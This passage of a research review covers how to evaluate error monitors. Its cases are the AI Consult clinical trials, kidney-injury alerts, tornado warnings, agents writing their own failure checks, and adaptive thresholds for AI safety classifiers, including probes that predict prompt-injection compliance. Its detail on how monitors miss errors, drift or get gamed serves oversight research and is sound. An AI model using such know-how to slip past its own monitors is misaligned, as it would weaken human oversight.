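The physicians often disagreed about whether there was an error. Two of them rated each of 1,387 visits, with a kappa of 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the physicians never saw the colours, random disagreement makes the three groups look more alike than they are, so it can't explain why the error rate rises from green to red.

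For example, suppose 30% of diagnoses are really wrong, and each physician marks 65% of the wrong ones and 17% of the right ones as errors. Two such physicians would agree about as weakly as these did. The true error rates for the diagnosis column would then be about 61% for red, 38% for yellow and 7% for green. By the same reasoning, AI Consult's real effect on errors could be larger than the measured one.

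A mistake that the physicians shared with AI Consult would bias the results the other way. Both judged a visit by its notes, so a poorly written note could look like poor care to both. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing longer notes, typically 600 characters compared with 490, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care. The measured fall in treatment errors was larger when OpenAI's models rated the visits instead, at 22% with GPT-4.1 and 19% with o3. One possible reason, which Korom and colleagues acknowledge, is that clinicians whose notes are checked by a language model may learn to write what language models check for.

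### Coaching and learning

Penda measured whether clinicians acted on flags mainly by the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last verdict on at least one part of the visit was red. At first this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so displaying the red flags made almost no difference. Penda reviewed the flags, judged most of them good, and started coaching. It told clinicians their rates and how they ranked among colleagues, appointed a respected clinician in each clinic to give weekly feedback, and praised those who used the tool well. The share left in red then fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others.

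The effect on errors also grew. In the first month, diagnostic errors were only 6% lower with AI Consult and treatment errors 4% lower, and both differences could have been due to chance. Penda also revised the prompt that month and fixed a fault that had delayed the flags, so the study can't separate the effects of coaching, speed and thresholds. Coaching didn't work for everyone either, as the clinicians who left the most visits in red improved at first and then slipped back.

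Clinicians also learned to avoid red flags. The share of visits whose first verdict was red fell from 45% to 35% when clinicians could see the flags, but stayed at 45% to 50% in shadow mode, when they couldn't. The fall is therefore unlikely to have come only from Penda making the prompt more lenient. A comparison between groups includes the errors that clinicians learned not to make, which a count of errors corrected after a flag would miss.

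Shadow mode also kept potentially useful warnings from clinicians. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the group without AI Consult, and the hidden output included several red flags about the need for a closer check of the heart and lungs. An infant with low oxygen died in the AI Consult group during the first month, when red flags didn't always appear on the screen. Penda's reviewers thought that AI Consult's advice might have prevented both deaths if clinicians had seen and followed it.

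### No clear effect on patients

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. It assigned their 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. Because the trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, no clinician could learn from the flags on one patient and apply the lesson to a patient in the comparison group.

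The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients, and a panel of family physicians decided which cases counted as failures. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which clinicians had AI Consult.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not (94 of 4,654). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, or 23% lower odds of failure with AI Consult. The 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds.

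The raw percentages slightly favour working without AI Consult, while the adjusted ratio favours working with it. This can happen when the two groups' patients come from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of those in the other group. If treatment failed more often at clinics that supplied more of the AI Consult patients, regardless of who treated them, the raw comparison would make AI Consult look worse than it is. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it isn't precise enough to establish a benefit.

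In a sample of 2,000 visits, notes by clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts.

| Question | Panel's answer |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 49.4%, mostly 42.4%, neutral 4.0%, unsafe or inappropriate to some degree 4.2% |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not at all 23.2% |
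| Was the clinician's choice justified? | Yes 28.4%, no 71.6% |

Advice can be safe and appropriate even if the clinician's original plan was also acceptable, so the 92% in the first row does not measure precision.

The other two rows suggest that a lot of good advice was wasted. The panel disagreed with the clinician's choice in 716 cases, but clinicians had rejected the advice completely in only 232. So in at least 484 cases, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice and the panel still thought the choice was wrong. If every flag that led to any change were counted as a success, most of these cases would be included. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it measured what happens when clinicians are free to ignore it.

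Getting clinicians to follow more advice helps only if the advice is good. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians used an earlier version of the tool that they had to call up themselves. The model gave harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool fully removed a risk that was present in the clinician's first notes. That is fewer than two risks removed for each harmful recommendation adopted, though these counts don't measure severity.

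### How notes can improve without a detectable change in outcomes

The trial was too small to detect the benefit we would expect from the first study. Suppose treatment errors caused every treatment failure, and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors, as it did in 2025. The failure rate would then fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. A trial would need about 92,000 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and more after accounting for patients who share a clinician. The trial's designers had planned for a fall from 2% to 1%.

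In practice, treatment errors don't cause every failure. One of the researchers points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up whatever the clinician does. If a treatment error only doubled a patient's risk of failure, preventing 13% of errors would reduce failures from 2.0% to 1.9%.

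The comparison group may also have performed unusually well, which would make AI Consult's effect look smaller. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, and the trial began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may have kept habits they had learned from the tool.

A less favourable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. The trial detected no difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, in malaria prescriptions, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons were small, with only 315 patients in the antibiotic one, so they don't rule out better care, but they don't support the idea that clinicians' decisions improved as much as their notes.

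Patients' own reports are also an imperfect measure of the quality of care. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better eight days after the visit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered. In the same follow-up data, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those whose medicines were all appropriate (12.3%). Some patients probably wanted the unnecessary medicine, so a tool that stopped it could make them less satisfied.

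### Reviewers who had seen the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviews of notes can be trusted. Health workers with less training than a doctor examined 660 patients at two clinics in Nigeria. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments on it, and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without being told which was which.

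The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model helped them provide better care for 95%. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's comments lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Plans with a missing medicine became slightly less common, but the number of useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

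Academic physicians, who saw only the notes, reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients.

| Same 59 patients | Original plans with an error | Change after the model's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who examined the patient | 93% | −3.6 points (could be chance) |
| Academic physicians who read the notes | 63% | −15.8 points |

Abaluck and colleagues argue that reviewers who see only the notes, like those in the 2025 study of AI Consult, can check whether a record is consistent but can't account for what the clinician missed or didn't write down. The objection is serious, but the Nigerian result doesn't prove the academic reviewers wrong. Much of the gap seems to come from patients with high blood pressure, whom the model often recommended treating. The academic physicians had more training and may have judged the long-term risks better. The clinic physicians may have known that a patient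 had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the medicine. The 59 patients also weren't typical, because the researchers picked cases with serious errors or large changes.

Laboratory tests gave evidence that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The model's comments led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, which found one case of each. The comments also led them to drop 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative and one positive.

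Asking health workers to approve each suggestion did little to separate good advice from bad. The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient, and GPT-5 classified each by whether it would bring the plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would bring it closer and 34% of those that would take it further away.

The study is a limited test of a monitor. The model commented on every plan, so it had no threshold for staying silent. The health workers' plans also never affected treatment, which protected the patients but kept the researchers from measuring outcomes.

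### Correct alerts that didn't help

Even correct flags may be useless if recipients don't know what to do about the problem. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert for a sudden loss of kidney function, which hospital staff often overlook. The alert appeared when a doctor or other prescriber opened the patient's record. It relied on a standard blood test, and its precision was close to 100%. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients in the trial were wrongly identified as having the condition, because of laboratory errors.

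The trial randomly assigned patients at six US hospitals to visible or silent alerts. Staff who saw the alerts ordered a fluid drip for 38% of patients, compared with 35% in the silent group, and recorded the kidney problem for 70%, compared with 63%. But 21.3% of patients with visible alerts got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of patients with silent alerts. The relative risk was 1.02, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.13. Doctors have no proven general treatment for the condition, and the alert gave no advice specific to the patient.

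At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with visible alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those with silent ones. Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause and found none. Extra fluids didn't explain the higher death rate, and neither did the number of other alerts that staff received, which is evidence against alert fatigue. The researchers grouped hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, so the finding needs confirmation. It is still a good reason not to assume that an extra warning is harmless. The ethics boards had assumed this when they let the trial go ahead without patients' consent.

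Later studies also found that alerts changed care without reducing deaths. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested an alert for acute kidney injury, combined with recommended actions, in a trial of 2,208 patients. Staff diagnosed and treated the condition more often, but patients did no better. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. However, the condition was less likely to get worse where staff received alerts, so the alerts may have some benefit.

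### What a trial can't show about other thresholds

Each of these studies compared one version of a tool with no visible tool. Neither study of AI Consult can show whether patients would have done better with half as many red flags or twice as many. Shadow mode can't show this either, because nobody responds to its flags.

Comparing two thresholds directly usually takes even more patients than comparing a monitor with no monitor, because the difference in outcomes is likely to be smaller. Halving the difference that a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of patients it needs. Researchers can reduce this number by studying only the outputs that the lower threshold would flag and the higher one would not. With operating points A and B from the theory section and a 10% error rate, these are 150 of every 1,000 outputs. A trial could show the flag for a random half of those 150 and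 withhold it for the rest. The other 850 outputs, which both thresholds treat alike, would then not dilute the result.

That design would still miss any effect of the extra flags on how people respond to the other flags. To measure alert fatigue, a trial has to assign different clinicians or teams to different thresholds and keep them there long enough for habits to form. Errors found by independent reviewers would be a practical outcome for such a trial because they are far more common than treatment failures, but some of the reviewers would also have to see the patients.

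Changing the model raises a similar problem. Both studies of AI Consult used GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues caution that their result is specific to that version. A newer model with the same prompt could have a different catch rate and warning burden, and clinicians might trust it more or less.

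## Results over time: telling a better monitor from a moved threshold

A monitor's catch rate can rise because the monitor has become better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. It can also rise because someone lowered the threshold, because the watched system now makes errors that are easier to catch, or because evaluators changed what they count as a catch. An operator who sees only the catch rate can't tell which of these happened.

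### A lower threshold or a better monitor

Suppose a monitor had a catch rate of 60% and a burden of 5% last year. The table shows two possible results for this year, with counts for 1,000 outputs of which 100 are wrong.

| | Catch rate | Burden | d′ | Errors caught | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 60 | 45 |
| This year, lower threshold | 75% | 12% | 1.85 | 75 | 108 |
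| This year, better monitor | 72% | 5% | 2.23 | 72 | 45 |

The lower threshold gives the highest catch rate, but d′, the measure of separation from the theory section, is about the same as last year's. Last year's monitor would have caught about 77% of errors with its threshold set for a burden of 12%. The monitor that catches 72% is a real improvement because it finds 12 more errors with no more false flags.

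Lowering the threshold may still have been a good decision. It caught 15 more errors and added 63 false flags, about 4 per extra catch, which many operators would accept. But lowering the old monitor's threshold a year earlier would have had the same result.

Small changes in d′ mean little, because d′ can change with the threshold alone, as it did for NEWS2. Comparing catch rates at the same burden avoids this problem. Chance can also change d′. With 200 errors and 1,000 correct outputs from each year, the rise from 1.90 to 2.23 would only just be statistically significant.

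### When the errors change

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, and the watched system then learns to avoid most of its easy errors.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Caught | Missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 78 | 22 | 78% |
| After | 20 | 20 | 24 | 16 | 60% |

The monitor hasn't changed, and it misses fewer errors than before, but its catch rate has fallen by 18 points. Conversely, if the system made 180 easy errors and 20 hard ones, the catch rate would rise to 84%, but the number of missed errors would also rise, to 32.

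Calculating d′ doesn't solve this problem. In the example, at a burden of 5%, d′ falls from 2.42 to 1.90, just as it would if the monitor had got worse. The evaluator needs to measure the catch rate for each kind of error, then apply the new rates to the old mix of errors. This gives the overall catch rate the monitor would have had if the errors hadn't changed, which in the example is still 78%. The evaluator has to define the kinds without looking at the flags, for example by the type of bug. If errors counted as easy when the monitor caught them and hard when it missed them, the catch rates would be 100% for easy errors and 0% for hard ones, however good the monitor was.

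This shift is likely whenever the people or models being monitored learn from the flags, as the clinicians at Penda did. They can most easily learn to avoid the errors the monitor flags, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones it misses.

### Three decades of tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service has records of its tornado warnings since 1986. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) uses them to separate changes in forecasters' skill from changes in how readily they warn. The percentages below are averages of the yearly figures, and a tornado counts as caught only if the warning came before it touched down.

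| Years | Tornadoes warned in advance | Main change, according to Brooks and Correia |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–89 | 24% | – |
| 1990–94 | 37% | Better separation, probably from new radar |
| 1995–98 | 53% | Lower threshold |
| 1999–2004 | 65% | Better separation again |
| 2005–11 | 66% | Little change |
| 2012–16 | 53% | Higher threshold |

The catch rate was 53% in both 1995–98 and 2012–16, but Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters kept the skill they gained in the early 2000s. If so, the later warnings should have included fewer false alarms than the earlier ones.

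Several pieces of evidence suggest that a higher threshold was the main reason for the fall in 2012. The share of warnings that were false also fell, whereas a loss of skill would normally make both measures worse. The timing fits too, because people had called for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, including one that devastated Joplin, Missouri. Changes in tornado strength explain less than a tenth of the fall. Perhaps the best evidence is that warnings for severe thunderstorms, which faced no such pressure over false alarms, showed little or no change in 2012.

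Besides the change in threshold, forecasters began issuing more warnings that lasted about 30 minutes instead of 45. A tornado is less likely to occur during a shorter warning, and Brooks and Correia think this also lowered the catch rate.

The analysis has a weakness that goes back to Finley's forecasts. Nobody counts the times forecasters considered a warning, decided against it and saw no tornado, so nobody can calculate the burden directly. Brooks and Correia therefore assume that a tornado occurs in 10% of the situations where forecasters seriously consider a warning.

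Rough figures show how much this assumption matters. In 2008–11, forecasters warned of 66% of tornadoes in advance, and about 75% of warnings were false. In 2012–16, they warned of 53%. Brooks and Correia found that the catch rate fell about twice as much as the share of false warnings, which implies that about 69% of warnings were false in the later period.

| Assumed share of situations with a tornado | Burden, 2008–11 | Burden, 2012–16 | d′, 2008–11 | d′, 2012–16 |
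|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 6% | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| 10% | 22% | 13% | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 50% | 29% | 0.42 | 0.61 |

The level of d′ depends heavily on the assumption, so these records can't show how skilled the forecasters are in absolute terms. But no row shows a large loss of skill in 2012, which supports the main conclusion.

That reasoning requires the assumed share to stay the same over time. An earlier analysis by Harold Brooks had concluded that skill was roughly constant through most of the 1990s. Glahn (2005), a Weather Service scientist, objected that better science might turn some difficult situations into trivially easy ones, which would change the share. According to the table, if the share had been 10% before 2012 and 5% afterwards, d′ would have risen from 1.18 to 1.61, and the same records would indicate a large gain in skill.

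Glahn also noted that staff search harder for signs of a tornado where they expected one. A weak tornado is therefore more likely to enter the records if forecasters warned of it, which raises the measured catch rate. This is verification bias again. Glahn doubted it was the main reason for the improvement since 1986.

The records also show how forecasters in effect weighed misses against false alarms. *The Relationship Between ROC, Performance, and the Quality-Decision Threshold Diagrams* (Brooks, 2020) proposes plotting a system's separation against the cost ratio that its threshold implies. Given the 10% assumption and the figures above, forecasters acted as if catching one more tornado was worth about 7 false alarms before 2012 and about 5 afterwards. Whether that was an improvement depends on the real costs of misses and false alarms, which Brooks and Correia say nobody had estimated.

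### Changes in what counts as a catch

Until October 2007, the official catch rate also counted tornadoes as caught if they were already on the ground when the warning came. By that definition, the catch rate fell from 79% in 2011 to 64% in 2016. If only advance warnings count, it fell from 70% to 50%. Part of this larger drop occurred because more warnings came late.

The Weather Service's official lead time, the average notice that warnings give, can also rise without any improvement in forecasting. Since late 2007, the Service has divided each tornado into one-minute segments and averaged the notice over all of them. IDA's *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025) points out that this average rises when tornadoes last longer, even if forecasters issue their warnings no earlier.

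More recent figures fit a higher threshold. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, examined the records up to 2022. The Service met its goal of keeping false alarms to at most 71% of warnings in 9 of the 12 years after 2010, but it has missed its goals for catch rate and lead time since 2011. Bewley and colleagues cite the threshold explanation but couldn't determine the cause themselves.

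The published series ends before the Weather Service lost many of its staff in 2025. Dineen (2026), in *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season*, describes an afternoon in April 2026 when five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City after the local forecast had given no chance of any. Several weather-balloon launches in the region had been late or missing that morning. Less data would reduce separation, and changing the threshold can't fully make up for that. But one bad forecast can't show that separation has fallen nationally, and Gerard (2026), in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, argues that recent problems with warnings aren't specifically due to the cuts. To tell whether skill has fallen, we would need both the catch rate and the false alarms for the same years.

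### Self-improving agents and the checks they write

AI agents can now write a program for a task, study its failures and revise it over several rounds. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tests whether these revisions also make the programs better at detecting their own failures. The agents wrote programs for five kinds of task, such as adding and removing servers for a simulated online service or playing the arcade game Seaquest. In some formats, they also had to write checks that raise an alarm when an assumption behind the program stops being true, which calls the agent back to repair it.

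The researchers then changed the environment in ways that still left the task possible, and counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original performance. In one case, they made the divers swim away from the submarine. Rescues fell from 3.6 per game to none. The program checked that the number of divers on board rose whenever the submarine reached one, but the submarine never reached another diver, so the check never produced a result and no alarm went off.

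Over three generations of the server programs, the share of failures that the checks missed fell from 95% to 79% to 64%. Cao and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for each generation alongside these figures, so some of the drop may have come from checks that raised alarms more readily. The failures may also have changed, because each generation had different programs, which could fail under different conditions. Slow progress wouldn't be surprising, since the agents kept a new version only if it did the task better, and nothing in the process rewarded better checks.

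Other experiments in the study do include false alarms, and they show clearly how a moved threshold differs from a better monitor. (The values of d′ here are rough, because the catch rates count sets of ten episodes and the false-alarm rates count single ones.)

- **A more sensitive rule.** The standard checks in Seaquest caught 48% of failures and alarmed in 21% of unchanged episodes. Cao and colleagues recalculated the results with a rule that needed only one sign of trouble. The catch rate rose to 89%, but the checks then alarmed in 79% of unchanged episodes. Separation was no better, and d′ fell from about 0.8 to 0.4.
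- **Better checks.** For new Seaquest programs, the researchers told the agent Codex that a failed check was the only thing that would call it back. The catch rate rose from 31% to 94%, while alarms in unchanged episodes rose only from 6% to 10%. That takes d′ from about 1.1 to 2.8. Every program now had a check that rescues were still happening, and without those checks the catch rate would have been 30%.
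- **Fewer alarms of every kind.** Mistral-Medium-3.5 received the same explanation for a task in which programs compile a daily report. Its catch rate fell from 49% to 13%, which looks like a large loss of skill. But alarms on unchanged days also fell, from 50% to 13%. Both sets of checks alarmed about as often whether or not anything was wrong, so there was no skill to lose.

### Which correct cases the burden includes

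Cao and colleagues also built a general monitor that uses no task-specific information. It records the normal range of many statistics over 20 ordinary runs and raises an alarm when a later run leaves those ranges. It missed 5% of failures in Seaquest, 18% in another arcade game and 0% in the server task. It raised alarms in at most 3% of unchanged episodes.

Those figures are excellent, but many changes to the environment did little harm, and the general monitor also raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of the cases in which the program still worked after a change. The table compares the monitor's results in Seaquest with those of the programs' own checks and of a simple outcome rule, which raises an alarm when the number of rescues falls below half the program's usual average.

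| Monitor | Catch rate | Burden, unchanged episodes | Burden, changed but still working | d′ with the first burden | d′ with the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs' own checks | 48% | 21% | 23% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| General monitor | 95% | 3% | 69% | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Outcome rule | 93% | 5% | 11% | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The general monitor looks best if only unchanged episodes count as correct cases, but the outcome rule looks much better if changed cases count too. The general monitor is good at detecting change, but changed cases don't always fail. Only 36% of the changed Seaquest cases it flagged were failures, compared with 82% for the outcome rule.

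A monitor's burden depends on the mix of correct cases, just as its catch rate depends on the mix of errors. If the environment has changed in 5% of the cases where a program works, the general monitor's burden is about 6%. If it has changed in half of them, the burden is about 36%. A monitor tested under familiar conditions could raise many more false flags as conditions drift, even if its threshold stays the same and the watched program still works. Reporting separate burdens for familiar and unfamiliar cases would reveal this.

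A high warning burden on harmless changes may be acceptable if false alarms do little harm. In simulated ten-day runs of the server task, the general monitor called the agent in 83% of the runs, compared with 42% for the programs' own checks. The general monitor still gave better results overall unless each call was counted as equal to losing 3.7 days of the program's work.

The outcome rule can't be used when a program has no way to check whether it succeeded. The daily-report task is one such case, and the general monitor missed 61% of failures there. The sample of changes is also small. Five changes account for 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures, so the catch rates could be quite different with other changes.

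### A monitor that learns from stored experience

A monitor can also learn by keeping examples of past successes and failures. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage monitor of this kind for AI agents that answer hard questions through repeated searches.

1. At every step, a quick check compares how uncertain the agent's reasoning is with how much the documents it found disagree. Past successful steps show how the two usually go together. The check flags a step that differs from the usual pattern by more than two standard deviations.
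2. A language model then examines the flagged step. It looks up two similar steps from past successes and two from past failures, decides whether the agent has made an error, and if so suggests a correction.

With this monitor, the search agent Tongyi-DeepResearch answered 62 of 100 questions correctly on one benchmark, compared with 51 without it. A language model that reviewed every step without stored examples raised the score to only 55. Removing the stored examples from the new monitor lowered the agent's score from 62 to 53, so they seem to help.

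The evaluation's measurements are useful, but they include neither a catch rate nor a warning burden, so they don't show how often the monitor flags steps that were fine.

| What Sun and colleagues measured | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | Whether the gain came from better flags or from better suggestions |
| How often the monitor finds the faulty step in a failed run | How it behaves in runs without an error |
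| How often two people both judged a suggestion reasonable, in 100 sessions that triggered the second stage | Errors in sessions that didn't trigger it |
| Running time | Harm from unnecessary corrections |

The share of correct answers does reflect any harm from false flags, since an agent that abandons sound reasoning may get the question wrong. This measure may be enough for someone who only wants to use this agent with this monitor. But Theron's experiments with small models showed that the effect of a false flag depends on the recipient, so the result may not carry over to an agent that reacts differently.

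The design allows a rough estimate of the burden. If the differences from the usual pattern follow a normal distribution, about 4.6% of successful steps will lie more than two standard deviations away. If the steps are also independent, a run of 20 successful steps has a 61% chance of triggering the second stage at least once. The second stage can dismiss a false trigger, but the published results don't show how often it does.

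Sun and colleagues also tried other thresholds and found that two standard deviations gave the most correct answers. They compared the thresholds on the same benchmark that produced the score of 62, so the score may be slightly too high if they used that comparison to choose the threshold.

The main tests used a memory built in advance from 500 past runs, so they compare a monitor with and without experience rather than following one as it learns. Sun and colleagues also describe an optional version that keeps adding new examples during use. It labels each step using its own judgements, without being given the correct answers, so it can store an error it missed as a success. If its operator then recalculated the usual pattern from the growing memory, those errors could widen the range treated as normal, and the monitor would flag less and less even though the threshold was still set at two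 standard deviations.

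## Testing and reporting on a monitor while it learns

If a monitor keeps learning, test results from January may not describe the monitor running in June. The usual way to test a learning system is test-then-train, or prequential evaluation, which tests the system on each output before training it on that output.

1. The monitor scores a new output and either flags it or doesn't.
2. The evaluator saves the score, the flag and the monitor's version.
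3. Someone finds out whether the output was wrong.
4. The evaluator compares that answer with the saved flag and updates the catch rate or the burden.
5. Only then does the monitor learn from the answer.

The order matters because a monitor that has already learned the answer for an output could flag it correctly from memory.

### Running averages and moving windows

Suppose the monitored system makes 100 errors a month, and the monitor catches 80% of them for nine months and 50% in the tenth. The ten-month average is 77%, which hides the serious failure in the last month. Averages can also hide improvement. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012) point out in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms* that mistakes a system made early on, when it had seen few examples, can strongly influence an average over its whole history.

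They recommend forgetting old results. One way is a moving window, which counts only the most recent cases. Another is a fading factor, which multiplies the old totals by a number such as 0.999 before adding each new result, so the evaluator doesn't have to store past cases.

A short window reflects changes in the catch rate quickly, but its estimate is noisy. In the example, the catch rate over the last 100 errors is 50%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 60%. If the window covered only the last 20 errors and the monitor caught 10 of them, the interval would be 27% to 73%.

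A window may also contain no errors, which leaves the catch rate undefined. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the probability of this as (1 − error rate) raised to the number of outputs in the window. At a 1% error rate, a window of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and it takes 299 outputs to bring that chance below 5%. Error-free windows are more common when errors come in bursts. In one simulation with bursts, 58% of windows had no errors, although the formula predicted under 1%. Some software records an undefined catch rate as zero, which makes a window with no errors look like one in which the monitor missed every error.

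A better design keeps one window for the latest wrong outputs and another for the latest correct ones. Prati and de Faria tested alarms that work this way and found that they went off no more often when only the error rate changed than when nothing changed. A standard alarm that tracks the overall error rate raised false alarms in up to 70 percentage points more of the runs. The drawback of separate windows is that a window of 200 errors may cover several months if errors are rare.

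### Answers that arrive late

A bug may be found months after the monitor checked the code. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) describes the standard solution, which is to keep each case in a queue until its outcome is known, then score the prediction the monitor made when the case arrived. Running today's monitor on the old code would be unfair, because it may have learned from similar bugs since then.

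Delays cause more trouble when caught errors are confirmed sooner than missed ones are found. Reviewers often check flags within days. At the end of a month in which the monitor caught 80 of 100 errors, the evaluator may know about all 80 catches and none of the misses. The catch rate would then appear to be 100% and fall towards 80% as people found the misses, so the latest month tends to look best. The evaluator can avoid this by grouping results by the date of the output and measuring each month's catch rate after the same delay, or by auditing a random sample of recent unflagged outputs straight away.

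For some cases, the correct answer never becomes available. Prati and de Faria simulated a system that, like a lender, gets the outcome of every case it lets through but of only 10% of those it flags. The catch rate calculated from the available outcomes was 43 percentage points too low, and adding a short delay before outcomes arrived made little difference. Most error monitors have the opposite problem, because people check the flagged cases and ignore the rest.

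The proposed remedy is to fill each gap with an estimated probability that the case is positive, and replace it when the real answer arrives. This removed nearly all the bias in the simulation, but on real card fraud records with simulated delays, the catch rate was still 14 points too low. Weighting each audited case by its chance of selection was accurate to within half a point on the same records. The estimated probabilities also come from the model's own scores, so if answers take longer to arrive than the window lasts, the model is in effect evaluated against its own predictions.

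### Why a fixed test set wears out

A fixed test set gives every version the same outputs to check, so any difference in results comes from the monitor. But each time developers use the set to choose a version, they tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance. Suppose 20 candidate versions all have a true catch rate of 80%, and the set contains 100 errors. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best will score about 87%. The developers then adopt that version as the starting point for the next round and report a gain of 7 points, even though its true catch rate is still 80%.

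Choosing a threshold on the test set has a similar effect. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that setting one model's threshold on separate data lowered its score for well-timed flags by about 0.12.

A fixed test set also becomes outdated as the monitored system changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) took monitors that read a model's internal activations and retested them after the model was updated. Storing the model's weights less precisely did little harm. The median drop in AUROC was 0.002, and only 1.5% of 480 cases had a large drop. But how often monitors failed depended on the type of update and the type of monitor, so a good result after one update doesn't show that a monitor will still work after others.

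A fresh random sample of recent outputs solves both problems, but it makes changes in the catch rate harder to interpret. If the rate rises from one month's sample to the next, the monitor may have improved or the errors may have become easier to catch. Evaluators therefore need both kinds of test. Running the previous version of the monitor on the new sample, without showing anyone its flags, also helps. If both versions do better than last month's result, the outputs have probably changed. If only the new version does, the monitor has probably improved.

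Developers should also report how many versions they have tried on the fixed set, because readers can't otherwise judge how worn it is.

### Holding the burden steady

Retraining can change a monitor's scores, so a threshold of 0.8 may produce a burden of 5% in one version and 12% in the next. The simplest fix is to collect the scores of recent correct outputs and set the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it.

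A monitor's false alarm rate can exceed its target even without retraining. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that predict whether an AI agent will obey an attacker's instructions hidden in the text it reads. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. Possible causes include a small sample and a difference between the cases used to set the thresholds and those used for testing.

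Gao also calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent correct cases to be 95% confident that the burden is at most 5%, and at least 299 to be equally confident that it is at most 1%. With exactly 59 cases, the threshold can't be lower than the highest score among them. The calculation covers only one choice of threshold, so an operator who recalibrates every week should expect the burden to exceed the limit in some weeks.

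Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method for changing conditions in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Applied to a monitor's burden, it adjusts a "level", the share of recent correct outputs that the threshold would flag. After each correct output:

new level = old level + step size × (target burden − F)

F is 1 if the monitor wrongly flagged the output and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.005, a false flag lowers the level by 0.475 percentage points, which raises the threshold. Each correct output that the monitor doesn't flag raises the level by 0.025 points. One false flag in 20 correct outputs therefore leaves the level where it started.

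The method doesn't require future outputs to resemble past ones, which is why *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) calls it an extension of conformal prediction to the fully online setting. The long-run burden approaches the target whatever the sequence of outputs. With the numbers above, the average burden is guaranteed to be within 1.9 percentage points of 5% over 10,000 correct outputs, but only within 19 points over 1,000, which is nearly useless. A larger step size tightens this guarantee but makes the threshold fluctuate more.

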